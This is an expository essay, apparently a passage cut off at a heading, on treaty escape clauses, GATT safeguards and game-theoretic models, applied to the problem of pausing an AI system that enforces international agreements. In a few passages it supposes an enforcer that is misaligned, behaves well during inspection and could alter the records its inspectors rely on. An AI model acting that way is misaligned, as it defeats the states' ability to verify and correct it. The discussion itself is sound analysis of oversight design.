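# Treaty escape clauses as models for suspending an AI enforcer of international agreements

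## What escape clauses are, and why an AI enforcer would need one

An escape clause is a treaty provision that lets a state temporarily suspend an obligation without breaching the treaty or leaving it. Trade agreements have escape clauses for industries badly hurt by a surge of imports, and human-rights treaties have them for wars and other public emergencies. Governments have used these clauses for decades, sometimes as the drafters intended and sometimes as cover for something else.

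That experience is relevant to how states might safely pause an AI enforcer, an AI system they have jointly empowered to detect breaches of an agreement and impose the agreed consequences. Several authors have proposed that rival states use one to police their agreements. None exists yet, so the evidence on pausing one comes from treaty practice, formal models and the proposals themselves.

Rival states often fail to make agreements that would benefit both, because neither can trust the other to comply. Suppose two states agree to cap their missile production. An AI enforcer could monitor satellite images and factory sensors and, if it found a breach, pay out a deposit that the offender had placed in escrow. If cheating is worth 10 to a government, losing the deposit costs it 30, and the enforcer catches half of all cheating, then the expected penalty is 15, which is more than the government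 would gain. But if any party could switch the enforcer off, a government that had cheated would do so as soon as the enforcer came close to catching it. The expected penalty would fall to zero, and the enforcer would no longer deter cheating.

Removing the switch creates the opposite problem, because nobody can then correct the system if it goes wrong. It may malfunction, for instance by mistaking a faulty sensor reading for a breach and fining an innocent state day after day. It may also be misaligned, pursuing aims other than those the states intended, perhaps in ways that no test revealed before they gave it power. A cautious government would probably refuse to sign an agreement that left it exposed to these risks.

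Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* describes a general form of this dilemma. It compares flexible treaty terms to insurance policies, because they make it safer for a state to join when it cannot foresee how the bargain will turn out. Terms that are too easy to use invite self-serving behaviour until cooperation breaks down, while terms that are too onerous may prevent agreement or lead to widespread violations once compliance becomes unexpectedly expensive. *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) collected eight case studies of how states build international institutions. Five tested the conjecture that states build in more flexibility when they are more uncertain about the state of the world, and all five supported it. This suggests that states would want flexibility in an agreement enforced by an untried AI, since they would be very uncertain about how it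 would turn out.

### Six ways to loosen a treaty

Treaty law has several devices that resemble one another and do different work.

| Device | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Escape clause | Lets one state put an obligation on hold for a time, under stated conditions | The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 let a country raise trade barriers temporarily when unforeseen imports seriously injured its producers |
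| Derogation | Does the same for certain human rights during a declared public emergency | The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state restrict public assembly in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation |
| General exception | Takes some conduct outside the obligation altogether, with no emergency and no end date | GATT permits trade restrictions necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health |
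| Suspension | Stops a treaty, or part of it, from operating between some or all parties while the treaty continues to exist | The European Community suspended its cooperation agreement with Yugoslavia in November 1991, after war had broken out there |
| Withdrawal | Ends a state's membership and its duties, usually after a notice period | The United States left the International Labour Organization in 1977 and later rejoined |
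| Amendment | Changes the text for the states that accept the change | United Nations members enlarged the Security Council from 11 seats to 15 in 1965 |

Unlike a state that withdraws, a state that uses an escape clause remains a member and is supposed to return to full compliance. Withdrawal clauses are more common in treaties than escape clauses, and withdrawals have been counted more thoroughly. Helfer reports 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, though only 191 of those agreements (3.5 percent) lost any members. The most common withdrawal clauses require six or twelve months' notice, and most don't require a reason.

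Neither withdrawal nor amendment would help much with a faulty AI enforcer. A state that withdrew would have to give up the whole agreement to escape the enforcer, and would remain under its authority until the notice period ended. An amendment requires negotiation, and under the default rules it binds only the states that accept it.

### The law when a treaty has no escape clause

The default rules are in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which dates from 1969 and took effect in 1980. The United Nations treaty database lists 119 parties. The United States has never ratified it, but many of its rules on suspension reflect customary law, which also binds states that have not joined the convention.

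Under Article 42, a state may suspend a treaty only on grounds found in the treaty itself or in the Convention. Article 57 lets the parties suspend a treaty as its terms provide, or at any time if they all consent. Unanimous consent is a weak protection against a malfunctioning AI enforcer, because a state that benefits from the malfunction can refuse. Article 58 lets some of the parties suspend provisions among themselves if the treaty does not prohibit it, the other parties keep their rights, and the treaty can still serve its purpose. Two states could hardly switch off a shared enforcer on those terms, because the other parties would also lose its protection.

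Article 60 deals with material breach, which means either repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured state may suspend or terminate the treaty. In a larger treaty, the other parties may do so if they agree unanimously, and a state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Where one party's breach radically changes the position of every other party, as it might in a disarmament treaty, any of them may suspend the treaty with respect to itself. All of these rights require a breach by a party. An AI enforcer is not a party, so its errors would not count as a breach by anyone unless a state had tampered with it.

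That leaves two grounds that do not depend on anyone's fault. Article 61 permits suspension when performance becomes temporarily impossible, but its wording concerns the disappearance or destruction of something indispensable to the treaty, and a misbehaving enforcer would still exist. Article 62 concerns a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. States seldom rely on Article 62, although Ukraine invoked the Convention in 2025 to suspend its obligations under the ban on anti-personnel mines. A state complaining of a misaligned enforcer would struggle to show that the change was unforeseen, because researchers have been warning about misaligned AI for years, and each new warning makes this harder.

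Two procedural rules make suspension harder still. Under Article 65, a state relying on the Convention's grounds must notify the other parties and normally wait at least three months for objections, and an AI enforcer could do a great deal of harm in that time. The article makes an exception for special urgency but does not define it. Under Article 44, a state must normally suspend the whole treaty or none of it. It may suspend particular clauses only if, among other conditions, they were not an essential basis of the other parties' consent. In an agreement between rivals, the enforcement clauses would almost certainly have been an essential basis.

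Customary law also has an emergency plea called necessity. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out its conditions in *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The act must be the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed. A state cannot use the plea if it contributed to the situation, or if the obligation itself rules the plea out. The Commission phrased the rule in the negative because it feared abuse, and gave Germany's occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914 as perhaps the classic example of such abuse.

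Hungary tested the plea in a dispute that resembles the AI case in some ways. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. In May 1989 Hungary suspended its part of the work, fearing for drinking water and wildlife, and later abandoned it. In its 1997 *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* judgment, the International Court of Justice accepted that the environment was an essential interest but still ruled against Hungary. The Court held that scientific uncertainty, however serious, could not alone establish a peril. Hungary's own Academy of Sciences had written that a trustworthy forecast would take at least five years of monitoring. The Court also found that Hungary had other remedies, such as treating the river water, which cost more but would have let the project continue. It added that Hungary could not be the sole judge of whether the conditions for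 the plea were met.

Evidence that an AI system is misaligned might well resemble Hungary's evidence, in that experts disagree, the worst effects lie in the future, and someone can always propose a further test. The International Law Commission leaves a little more room than the judgment alone might suggest. Some uncertainty about the future does not defeat the plea if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. An enforcer already seizing deposits from innocent states would be a much easier case, closer to the 1967 wreck of the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon*. Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil and drew no international protest. The hard case is an enforcer that several laboratories distrust but that has done nothing wrong so far.

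Even a successful plea only excuses the state while the emergency lasts. The treaty may be dormant, in the International Court of Justice's description, but it continues to exist, and the state must comply again as soon as the emergency ends. The state may also have to compensate its partners, as Hungary conceded. In the meantime, the partners may take measures of their own. Czechoslovakia responded to Hungary's suspension by building a substitute dam on its own territory, and in October 1992 it diverted 80 to 90 percent of the Danube's water into its own canal. The Court found that this was also unlawful, because it was out of proportion to the injury. The two states had no agreed procedure for a pause, so each improvised, and both broke a treaty that was still in force.

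### Suspending a duty and suspending an enforcer

Nearly all escape clauses suspend a duty. A country that raises its steel tariffs under a trade safeguard is temporarily released from one promise. Its other promises still hold, its partners' promises to it mostly hold, and a body outside its control can still review whether it used the clause properly. Overriding an AI enforcer would instead suspend the body that makes all the promises reliable. Every duty would legally remain in force, but nobody would be checking compliance, and states that never asked for the pause would lose their protection along with the state that did.

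In 1972 the International Court of Justice ruled that a state's unilateral suspension of a treaty does not by itself disable the clause that gives a court jurisdiction. The case concerned India's closing of its airspace to Pakistani aircraft. India claimed that its aviation treaties with Pakistan were suspended, but relied on those same treaties to appeal to the Court. Pakistan objected that India could not do both, and the Court sided with India on this point. Under the opposite rule, a state could escape judgment by announcing that the treaty was suspended.

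Half a century later, India was on the other side of the same principle. In April 2025 it declared the Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the rivers of the Indus basin between India and Pakistan, to be "in abeyance". An arbitration was already under way, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders a Supplemental Award on Competence* (2025) describes the tribunal's ruling on its own authority. Dawn's *The Hague court delivers major blow to India's IWT suspension* (2025) reported that India's declaration did not, in the tribunal's view, affect the tribunal's power to decide the dispute. By September 2026 the tribunal had also ruled unanimously that the declaration had no legal effect, as ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* reported. India rejected both decisions.

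A state cannot lawfully switch off a tribunal by suspending the treaty, but it can ignore the tribunal, which cannot make a state comply on its own. An AI enforcer that held the deposits or controlled the supplies could carry out its decisions without the state's cooperation, even if the government refused to recognise them. This would make it a better deterrent than a court. But states would lose defiance as an informal way out, so the agreement would need a formal one.

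The default law also fits poorly. Under Article 72 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, suspending a treaty releases the parties concerned from performing it during the suspension, unless the treaty provides otherwise. States pausing a suspect AI enforcer would want the missile cap to stay binding, so they would have to write that into the agreement. The closest precedent for stopping an enforcer while the duties continue is the United States' blocking of appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals court, and no escape clause provided for that.

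### Five questions for every clause

Escape clauses differ enough between trade, human rights, money and arms that comparing them needs a common set of questions.

- What triggers it? The trigger is the event or finding that must exist before a state may use the clause, such as serious injury to an industry or, for an AI enforcer, perhaps a failed audit.
- Who decides that the trigger has occurred? Under a self-judging clause the state using the clause decides for itself. Other clauses leave the decision, or a later review of it, to a court, a committee or a vote of the parties.
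- What stays in force? Human-rights treaties have a non-derogable core, meaning obligations that no emergency can suspend. An agreement with an AI enforcer would also need fallback enforcement: the monitoring and sanctions that apply while the usual enforcer is off.
- What does it cost? The price of escape is whatever a state must give up or suffer for using the clause. Helfer gives compensation to those harmed and exposure to international scrutiny as the usual forms.
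- How does it end? A return rule restores the obligation on a date, after an event or by a vote. Article 72 adds a duty not to obstruct resumption in the meantime, which for an AI enforcer would presumably cover wiping its records or dismantling its sensors. The parties would also have to agree on whether a repaired system is still the one they consented to.

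## How the price of escape can keep an agreement alive

An agreement can discourage governments from abusing an escape clause by charging them for its use or by having someone check that the emergency is real. If governments are charged, they escape only when they badly need to. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) presents a formal model of an agreement that charges. The model is about trade, but the reasoning applies to any long-running bargain in which governments are occasionally strongly tempted to break their word.

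### The game without an escape clause

Two states decide, period after period, whether to keep their trade barriers low (comply) or raise them (defect). Each state's payoff depends on what both do:

- D if it defects while its partner complies
- P if both comply
- N if both defect
- S if it complies while its partner defects

D is the largest payoff, followed by P, N and S. This makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each state does better by defecting whatever its partner does, yet both end up worse off than if both had complied. Repeating the game can sustain cooperation. Suppose each state complies until it sees a defection and then never complies again. A state that defects gains D − P once, a gain Rosendorff and Milner call B, and loses P − N in every later period.

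The weight of those later losses depends on the discount factor, δ. If δ is 0.9, a payoff in the next period counts for 90 percent of the same payoff now. The discounted losses add up to δ/(1 − δ) × (P − N), and cooperation survives if this total is more than B.

B changes from period to period. A jump in imports or a new technology may lead an industry to lobby much harder for protection, which makes defecting more attractive to its government. Each government knows how much pressure it faces today, but not how much its partner faces or how much either will face later. For cooperation to survive every such shock, the lost future must outweigh the largest possible B. Rearranged, the condition is:

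δ > max B / (P − N + max B)

Suppose that δ = 0.9, P = 5, N = 0 and S = −5. B is ordinarily 2, but in each period each state has a 5 percent chance of a crisis that raises B to 60. For simplicity, N stays at 0 even in a crisis. The condition then requires δ to exceed 60/65, or about 0.923, so a δ of 0.9 is too low. A government in crisis gains 60 by defecting and gives up a future worth only 9 × 5 = 45. The first crisis in either state therefore ends cooperation for good, on average after about ten periods.

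### Adding a price

Rosendorff and Milner then give each state a third option. It can escape, which brings the same payoff as defecting minus a price, k, and its partner does not retaliate. In practice the price might be compensation, or the cost of a plan to restructure the troubled industry. In the model it is simply lost, and the partner does not receive it. A state now behaves as follows:

- If B is below k, it complies.
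- If B is at least k, and k is no more than a critical value K, it escapes and pays.
- If B and k are both above K, it defects and leaves for good.

K is the price at which a state would be indifferent between paying to stay in the agreement and leaving it forever. Calculating K in the example requires the average value of membership per period if both states escape only in a crisis.

| Situation | Probability | Payoff to a state | Contribution to the average |
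|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state is in crisis | 0.9025 | 5 | 4.5125 |
| Only this state is in crisis | 0.0475 | 65 − k | 3.0875 − 0.0475k |
| Only its partner is in crisis | 0.0475 | −5 | −0.2375 |
| Both are in crisis | 0.0025 | 0 − k | −0.0025k |

The total is 7.3625 − 0.05k per period. A state that leaves gets 0 per period, so by leaving it gives up 9 × (7.3625 − 0.05k). K is the price that exactly equals this loss:

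K = 9 × (7.3625 − 0.05K), which gives K ≈ 45.7

The price must also be at least 2.15, or governments would escape in ordinary periods as well. The minimum is slightly above 2 because a state has to allow for the small chance that its partner escapes in the same period. Any price between 2.15 and 45.7 therefore keeps the agreement alive through every crisis.

| Price | What the states do | Value of the agreement to each state |
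|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both want to escape all the time, so the agreement restrains nobody | 0 |
| 3 | They comply in ordinary periods and escape in crises | 72 |
| 20 | The same | 64 |
| 45 | The same | 51 |
| 50, or no clause at all | They comply until the first crisis, which ends the agreement | 39 |

The lowest price that prevents routine use is best here, because a higher price wastes more without changing what anyone does. Real shocks vary in size, so a higher price would also deter escapes in moderately bad periods. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the two states negotiate the price before the game begins. Identical states choose whatever price makes the agreement most valuable. Unequal states would disagree. A state that can absorb shocks easily would want a high price, while one whose industries strongly influence its government would want a low one.

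The clause also lets much less patient governments cooperate. In the example, it lowers the required discount factor from 0.923 to about 0.23. Rosendorff and Milner argue that some price will sustain cooperation at any discount factor, but they count using the clause as cooperation. At a discount factor of 0.2, a government in the example would pay at most 1.8 to stay in the agreement, and a price that low would not prevent routine use of the clause.

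They also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to conclude. The political scientist James Fearon had pointed out that states bargain harder over terms they expect to live with for a long time. Terms that a state can occasionally escape are less worth fighting over. An AI enforcer would presumably make states bargain even harder, since the terms would be more difficult to evade once it was operating.

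### Why the institution only has to check the payment

Nobody in this model investigates whether a crisis is real. If the price is 10, a government in an ordinary period would pay 10 to gain 2, so only a government under severe pressure will pay. Nobody has to force payment either, because a government that escaped without paying would save 10 but lose about 62 when its partner treated this as a defection and stopped cooperating. The institution therefore only has to confirm that a state that escaped also paid, and tell the others. Rosendorff and Milner describe it as an information provider rather than an enforcer.

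Trade offers some support for the idea that a high price discourages escape, since governments have used cheap forms of protection far more often than the costly escape clause. But price cannot be the whole explanation. The World Trade Organization (WTO) made the clause cheaper, and governments still took only 20 safeguard measures under it in the WTO's first five years (Bown 2002).

The model also treats crises as external events that the clause does not cause. But lobbies may press harder for protection when they know their government can legally grant it. The danger is greater in currency policy, because speculators who expect a government to abandon a peg can force it to do so. Obstfeld concludes in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange Rate Escape Clauses* that a peg with an escape clause can turn out far worse than an irrevocable one.

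### Checking the emergency instead

The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc doubts that price makes escape clauses work. His *A Theory of the Design of Flexibility* (2016) argues that the standard explanation conflicts with the domestic politics that lead governments to sign trade agreements. In his account, trade law gave up compensation and came to rely on verifying that the emergency was severe and not of the state's own making. Rosendorff and Milner instead interpret the same history as a price cut, in which the WTO suspended the right to retaliate for the first three years to draw governments away from less desirable forms of protection.

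The two accounts lead to different rules. A government that is willing to pay but has no emergency may escape under a pure price rule but not under a pure verification rule. Pelc and Urpelainen (2015) note in *When do international economic agreements allow countries to pay to breach?* that some agreements treat a violation as permissible once the state has offered compensation, while others accept compensation only as a stopgap until the state complies in full. Rivals who had agreed to cap their missiles would probably want the stricter rule, since money does little to protect a state that now faces more missiles.

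Pelc's test has two parts because a test of severity alone would reward governments for creating their own emergencies. *The Evolving Design of Flexibility* (2016), a chapter of his book on trade rules, describes the escape provisions of trade law as responses to outside shocks whose effects should be temporary. In *The Great Recession and Beyond* (2016), the book's closing chapter, Pelc argues that law has little influence over behaviour in extraordinary circumstances, though it can require a government to notify others of what it is doing, identify which emergencies are valid, and keep emergency measures from spilling over into normal times.

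He also argues that governments value the paperwork required to invoke an exception. Loose exceptions have historically failed because states stopped using them, rather than because states abused them. One of his examples is the doctrine of changed circumstances, which survives in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention but which states treat as almost taboo, possibly because a state invoking a loose exception cannot show that it is acting in good faith. If so, a clause that let any state pause an AI enforcer without giving reasons might go unused even when the enforcer was malfunctioning, because every pause would look like an attempt to cheat.

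*Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) examines how much verification an agreement should require, given that verification takes money and time. In its model, a government knows how much political pressure it faces, but its partners do not. The government may set any tariff up to an agreed cap without explaining itself. To exceed the cap, it must pay for an investigation that reveals the true pressure. It may then set the tariff that is best for both countries together, which is lower than the one it would choose for itself.

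The best agreement allows escape only when the joint benefit of a higher tariff covers the cost of the investigation. That joint benefit is net of the harm to trading partners, so some governments that would willingly pay for an investigation must stay under the cap. Beshkar and Bond compare this restriction with the WTO's requirement that an industry suffer "serious" injury before its government can protect it.

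They also find that when investigations are more expensive, the cap should never be tighter and may need to be looser, which gives governments more freedom that they need not justify. But when a government's choices do a lot of harm abroad, the agreement should rely more on verification and less on discretion. WTO data fit this pattern, since sectors in which a country has more power over world prices tend to have lower caps and more safeguards. Halac and Yared's *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification* reaches a related result in a more general model. A cap with a verified escape is the best arrangement if verification is cheap enough, but may not be otherwise.

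In the numerical example, a perfect investigation would deter false claims at much lower cost than a price on escape. A government gains 2 by escaping in an ordinary period, so a fee of 1 would not deter it, but an investigation costing 1 would, because the investigators would reject the claim. Even if investigators wrongly approved one false claim in ten, a false claim would be worth only about 0.2 to the government making it, and any fee above that would deter it.

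### Making governments wait

*Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) studies governments whose partners can see that they are under pressure but cannot verify how much, even by investigating. In the model, greater pressure justifies a higher tariff, but a government acting alone nearly always sets its tariff too high. With no special pressure, for instance, the best tariff for the two countries together is zero, but a government acting alone would choose 0.05 in the model's units.

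Bagwell and Staiger prove that an agreement with a low cap for normal times and a higher one for emergencies does no better than a single cap if governments decide for themselves which applies. Any government that wants to exceed the low cap will declare an emergency, so the low cap has no effect on anyone. They examine several ways to make governments worse off for declaring an emergency falsely.

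One way to discourage false claims of emergency is to require a government that declares one to set its tariff at exactly the emergency level. A government under mild pressure would not want a tariff that high, so it has less reason to lie. Another way is to require a payment to the partner that rises with the pressure the government claims to face. If governments are patient enough, the right schedule of payments leads them to choose the best tariff in every period. The partner receives the money, so none of it is wasted. In the numerical example, the agreement with such payments would be worth about 74 to each state at any price that worked, since over time each would receive as much as it paid.

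A waiting period requires no payment. Under WTO rules, a country that protects an industry with a safeguard must generally wait at least as long as the protection lasted before doing so again. Bagwell and Staiger model a simpler version, in which a government that escapes in one period cannot escape in the next. Using the clause for a minor problem may therefore leave it unavailable during a serious one. They show that such a rule can make both countries better off than a single cap would. The proof assumes patient governments, an emergency cap only slightly above the normal one, and a fairly even spread of political pressure.

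In the earlier example, the frequency of crises affects whether a government saves the clause for one. With a one-period wait and no price, escaping in an ordinary period gains a government about 2 but leaves it without the clause in the next period. There is a 5 percent chance of a crisis then, when the clause would be worth 60. Discounted, that chance is worth roughly 0.9 × 0.05 × 60 = 2.7, so the government saves the clause. If crises occurred in only 3 percent of periods, the chance would be worth 1.6, and governments would escape as often as the rule allowed. A two-period wait would restore the deterrent but leave states without protection for longer.

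### When the emergency is a fault in the enforcer

All of these models concern a government that wants relief from its own obligation because of pressure at home. Some of their assumptions do not hold for a state that wants to pause a faulty AI enforcer.

A price separates governments by how badly they want to escape. That works in trade because the governments that most want to escape are those under severe domestic pressure, which the clause is meant to relieve. But a state about to be caught cheating wants a pause at least as badly as an innocent state that the enforcer has accused. If each stands to lose a deposit of 30, each would pay up to 30 for a pause that cancelled the penalty. The guilty state might pay more, since it could keep cheating during the pause. No price would deter the guilty state without also deterring the innocent one. Postponing penalties instead of cancelling them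 would reduce the guilty state's gain, if the evidence survived the pause.

A price also makes the first state to act bear the whole cost of a pause that may benefit everyone. Suppose a fault costs each of ten members 8, and the state that calls a pause must pay 20. No member would call one, even though together they are losing 80. The agreement could refund the payment if the fault proved to be real, but someone would then have to verify it.

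Rosendorff and Milner also assume that the crisis passes and that the future remains worth paying for. A recession usually ends by itself, but a misaligned AI system has to be repaired or replaced. If a government in the example believed the system had only a one-in-five chance of ever being repaired or replaced, the most it would pay to stay in the agreement would fall from 45.7 to about 12. A price that worked for temporary faults could therefore drive states out when the fault was most serious. Someone other than the enforcer would also have to hold the money and confirm the payment, since the enforcer would be switched off or under suspicion.

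Verification is in one respect easier for an AI enforcer than in trade, because the enforcer's logs and sensor readings could be open to every party, whereas political pressure is hidden inside a government. If a satellite sensor has failed, another instrument can show it. Misalignment is much harder to verify, because a system with the wrong aims may behave well throughout an inspection. Beshkar and Bond assume that a government can pay a known cost to learn the truth, but inspectors of an AI enforcer could spend a great deal and still be unsure, especially if the system produced the records they relied on or could alter them.

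Pelc's requirement that the state not have caused the emergency would also be hard to apply. A state could feed the enforcer false data, wait for it to make a mistake, and then demand a pause because it was malfunctioning. Inspectors would have to find the cause of the error as well as the error. A faulty enforcer could go on seizing deposits until they finished, but if states could pause it before the investigation, they could abuse the clause until the result came in.

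The two lessons from Beshkar and Bond's model also conflict here. One state's pause could leave every other member unprotected, which is a reason to require verification. But verifying misalignment would be expensive and unreliable, which in their model is a reason to allow more discretion. The model can't settle which reason should prevail, because investigations in it are always accurate.

A waiting period between uses requires no inspection, but it deters abuse only if states expect to need the clause again soon. Serious faults in a well-built enforcer ought to be rare, so a short wait would deter very little. A long wait would be dangerous if the first repair failed, because the state that reported the fault could not stop the enforcer when the fault came back.

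## Trade safeguards under GATT Article XIX

Most of these models are based on Article XIX of GATT, which lets a country temporarily protect producers seriously injured by a surge of imports. Trade lawyers call this protection a safeguard. The United States put the first detailed version of the clause into a 1942 trade agreement with Mexico, and Article XIX closely follows that version in substance.

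### A safeguard from start to finish

One of the earliest disputes was about women's fur felt hats, on which the United States agreed to lower its tariff in 1947. Fashion then moved towards velours and other special finishes, imports rose, and the United States withdrew the lower tariff. Czechoslovakia, which exported such hats, complained. The WTO's *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products*, a guide to how governments have applied the article, describes what a working party of GATT members decided in 1951.

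The working party asked whether an unforeseen development, combined with the tariff cut, had increased imports, and whether those imports had caused or threatened serious injury. It held that negotiators should expect hat styles to change, but that the Americans could not reasonably have foreseen how much this particular change would help their foreign competitors.

Injury was harder to judge. Imports had risen quickly while American production fell or stood still, but the working party could not tell from the figures whether the harm was serious. It gave the United States the benefit of the doubt, and Czechoslovakia lost because it had not disproved serious injury. This came close to making Article XIX a self-judging clause.

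Since 1995, the WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards* has required a government that wants to protect an industry to do more to prove its case. A national authority, such as the International Trade Commission in the United States, must investigate before the government acts. The authority gives public notice and lets importers, exporters and others present evidence and respond to one another. It examines how fast imports have grown, in absolute terms or relative to domestic production, and changes in the industry's sales, output, profits and employment. It must not blame imports for harm that something else caused, and it must publish its reasoning.

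The government notifies a WTO committee when it opens the investigation, when it finds injury and when it decides to act. It must also offer talks to the countries that export a substantial amount of the product. In August 2026, for example, India requested such talks about an American safeguard duty on quartz. Sangeetha G (2026) reported in *India Seeks WTO Consultations On Safeguard Duties By US On Quartz Exports* that India wanted to review the American evidence and protect its rights, and proposed meeting online.

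A safeguard may restrict imports only as much as the injury requires. It may be a higher tariff or a quota, though a quota should not normally push imports below their average for the last three representative years. It must apply to imports from all countries except developing ones with very small shares of the market. A government therefore can't single out the exporter responsible for the surge, and every safeguard is likely to annoy several trading partners.

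Those partners may ask for compensation, usually lower tariffs on something else they sell. If the talks fail, they may retaliate by withdrawing concessions of roughly equal value, after giving 30 days' notice. The other members can disapprove retaliation that goes too far, but under GATT they never did. In 1952 they formally considered Turkey's response to American protection of dried figs, and decided not to disapprove it.

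Compensation became rare. The GATT secretariat knew of only 20 cases before 1988 in which governments had agreed on compensation or offered it, and 18 of those dated from the 1950s and 1960s. Exporting countries increasingly turned to retaliation, which large economies could use more effectively than small ones.

### What the 1995 agreement changed

Article XIX allowed protection for as long as was "necessary" and set no time limit. Australia began restricting car imports in the mid-1970s and, after some interruptions, was planning in 1982 to continue for another three years. The European Community complained that the restrictions reserved 80 percent of the Australian market for local producers. The *Agreement on Safeguards*, which took effect with the WTO in 1995, added deadlines and other rules.

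| Matter | Article XIX alone | With the 1995 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Acting before the investigation ends | Allowed in critical circumstances | Allowed for up to 200 days, on clear preliminary evidence |
| Time limit | None | Four years, or eight with an extension (ten for developing countries) |
| Gradual relaxation | Not required | Required at regular intervals if the measure will last more than a year |
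| Using a safeguard again on the same product | No limit | A wait as long as the earlier measure lasted, and at least two years, with an exception for very short measures |
| Retaliation | Allowed after failed talks | Barred for three years if imports rose absolutely and the measure follows the rules |
| Export restraints agreed with the exporting country | Not mentioned | Banned |

Suppose a government imposes a provisional tariff on 1 January 2027. Its investigators have until 19 July to complete their work. The safeguard must end by the last day of 2030, unless a new finding shows that the industry still needs protection and is adjusting to competition. With that extension, it may run until the end of 2034. If it runs that long, the government must wait eight years, until 2043, before applying another safeguard to the same product, or four years if it is a developing country.

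If the investigation finds no serious injury or threat of it, the government should promptly refund the provisional tariff. A similar rule could partly address the problem of pausing an AI enforcer before anyone has inspected it. The pause could start at once, and a state that raised a false alarm would have to repay what it gained. Repayment works well for money, but it would not undo a missile programme that went ahead while the enforcer was off.

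The three-year bar on retaliation let countries impose many safeguards without penalty. The bar does not apply if imports grew only relative to domestic production, which can happen when domestic output falls and imports stay level.

### Why governments went elsewhere

The economist Chad Bown reports that governments used Article XIX 150 times between 1947 and 1994, or about three times a year. Australia, the European Community, the United States and Canada accounted for 111 of those cases. These figures by themselves don't show that governments had mostly accepted freer trade.

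Between 1987 and 1994, governments imposed 18 measures under Article XIX but more than 700 antidumping duties. An antidumping duty is an extra tariff on imports that a foreign company sells at an unfairly low price, typically below what it charges at home. Bown infers that demand for protection had continued. Governments were still escaping their promises, but through a procedure that suited them better.

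These counts somewhat overstate the gap. A safeguard covers imports from all sources, while an antidumping duty applies to particular exporting countries, so a government that wants protection from six countries may need six duties. Some of the 700 duties presumably dealt with real dumping. But even if only one in ten replaced a safeguard, governments used antidumping duties as a substitute almost four times as often as they used the safeguard clause.

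Governments favored antidumping duties partly because they could choose the target. Antidumping law also blamed foreign exporters, whereas a safeguard required the government to admit that its own industry could not compete. Bown's main explanation is that an antidumping duty could carry a lower expected cost from retaliation, and a later one. Suppose that protecting an industry would cost foreign exporters 100. If imports had risen only relative to domestic production, a safeguard could bring retaliation worth 100 immediately. The government could instead impose an antidumping duty on weak evidence and wait for its trading partners to challenge it at the WTO. If they won, WTO rules would limit their retaliation to the harm done, again 100. With a 60 percent chance of losing, the government faced an expected cost of 60, and any retaliation would come only after the case ended.

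This argument does not cover every case, because a government whose safeguard qualifies for the three-year bar faces no retaliation at first. Bown adds that many countries are too small to retaliate effectively, so a government that expects to harm only those countries has little reason to follow the more demanding procedure.

Governments also used voluntary export restraints, in which the exporting country agreed to limit its own sales. The NUS Centre for International Law's *WTO Unit 15 Safeguards* (2016) gives cars, steel and semiconductors as examples. The limits raised the price of each unit, which partly compensated the exporters at the expense of customers in the importing country. Weaker countries complained that larger ones forced such deals on them.

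In one British case, an export restraint replaced an Article XIX safeguard. The European Community had invoked the article to restrict British imports of black-and-white televisions from South Korea. In March 1978 many GATT members objected that the article did not permit action against a single country. The Community withdrew the measure after South Korea agreed to restrain its exports from June 1979. GATT's director-general wrote in 1984 that such restraints clearly broke the rules, and were "outside" GATT only because governments had not formally brought them there. The importing and exporting governments had both agreed to the deal, so neither had much reason to complain.

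The 1995 agreement banned these restraints and gave governments four years to phase out existing ones. Each importing member could keep one until the end of 1999, and the annex lists only one such exception, for Japanese vehicles sold to the European Community. But as Bown points out, the WTO's separate antidumping agreement still let an exporter avoid a duty by promising to raise its prices, which has much the same effect as limiting its sales.

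### The American steel tariffs of 2002 and 2003

The best-known safeguard under the new rules followed a surge of steel imports into the United States. In 2001 the Bush administration asked the International Trade Commission to investigate, and the commission found that imports had injured much of the industry. It attributed the surge to the financial crises in Asia and Russia, which had reduced demand for steel abroad and diverted steel to the United States, where the economy was strong and the dollar was rising.

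In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed safeguard tariffs of up to 30 percent on steel imports, planned to last three years. He exempted Canada, Mexico, Israel, Jordan and most developing countries. The European Union (EU) and China responded by opening steel safeguard investigations of their own, partly because they expected steel shut out of the American market to be sent to theirs.

Eight WTO members, including the EU, Japan and China, brought cases against the tariffs. The main dispute was over whether the trigger had been met, as Zhou and Fang (2023) explain in *'Unforeseen Developments' Before and After US*. The panel of trade experts that heard the case agreed that the crises were unforeseen. But it found that the United States had argued about steel in general while protecting particular products, and that its commission had not shown how the crises increased imports of each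 one. The Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals court, upheld this finding in November 2003. It also faulted the United States for counting imports from countries such as Canada and Mexico as evidence of injury and then exempting them from the tariffs.

The ruling removed the bar on retaliation, because that bar protects only safeguards that comply with the agreement. The EU prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American exports, some chosen because they came from politically important states. Bush lifted the steel tariffs on 4 December, six days before WTO members formally adopted the ruling, and said the tariffs had achieved their purpose.

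The threat of retaliation probably mattered a good deal, given the timing, though American manufacturers that used steel had also been lobbying against the tariffs. The case also exposed a gap in WTO remedies, which apply only to the future. The steel industry had received about twenty months of unlawful protection, and foreign producers got nothing for the sales they had lost.

### Why safeguards kept losing

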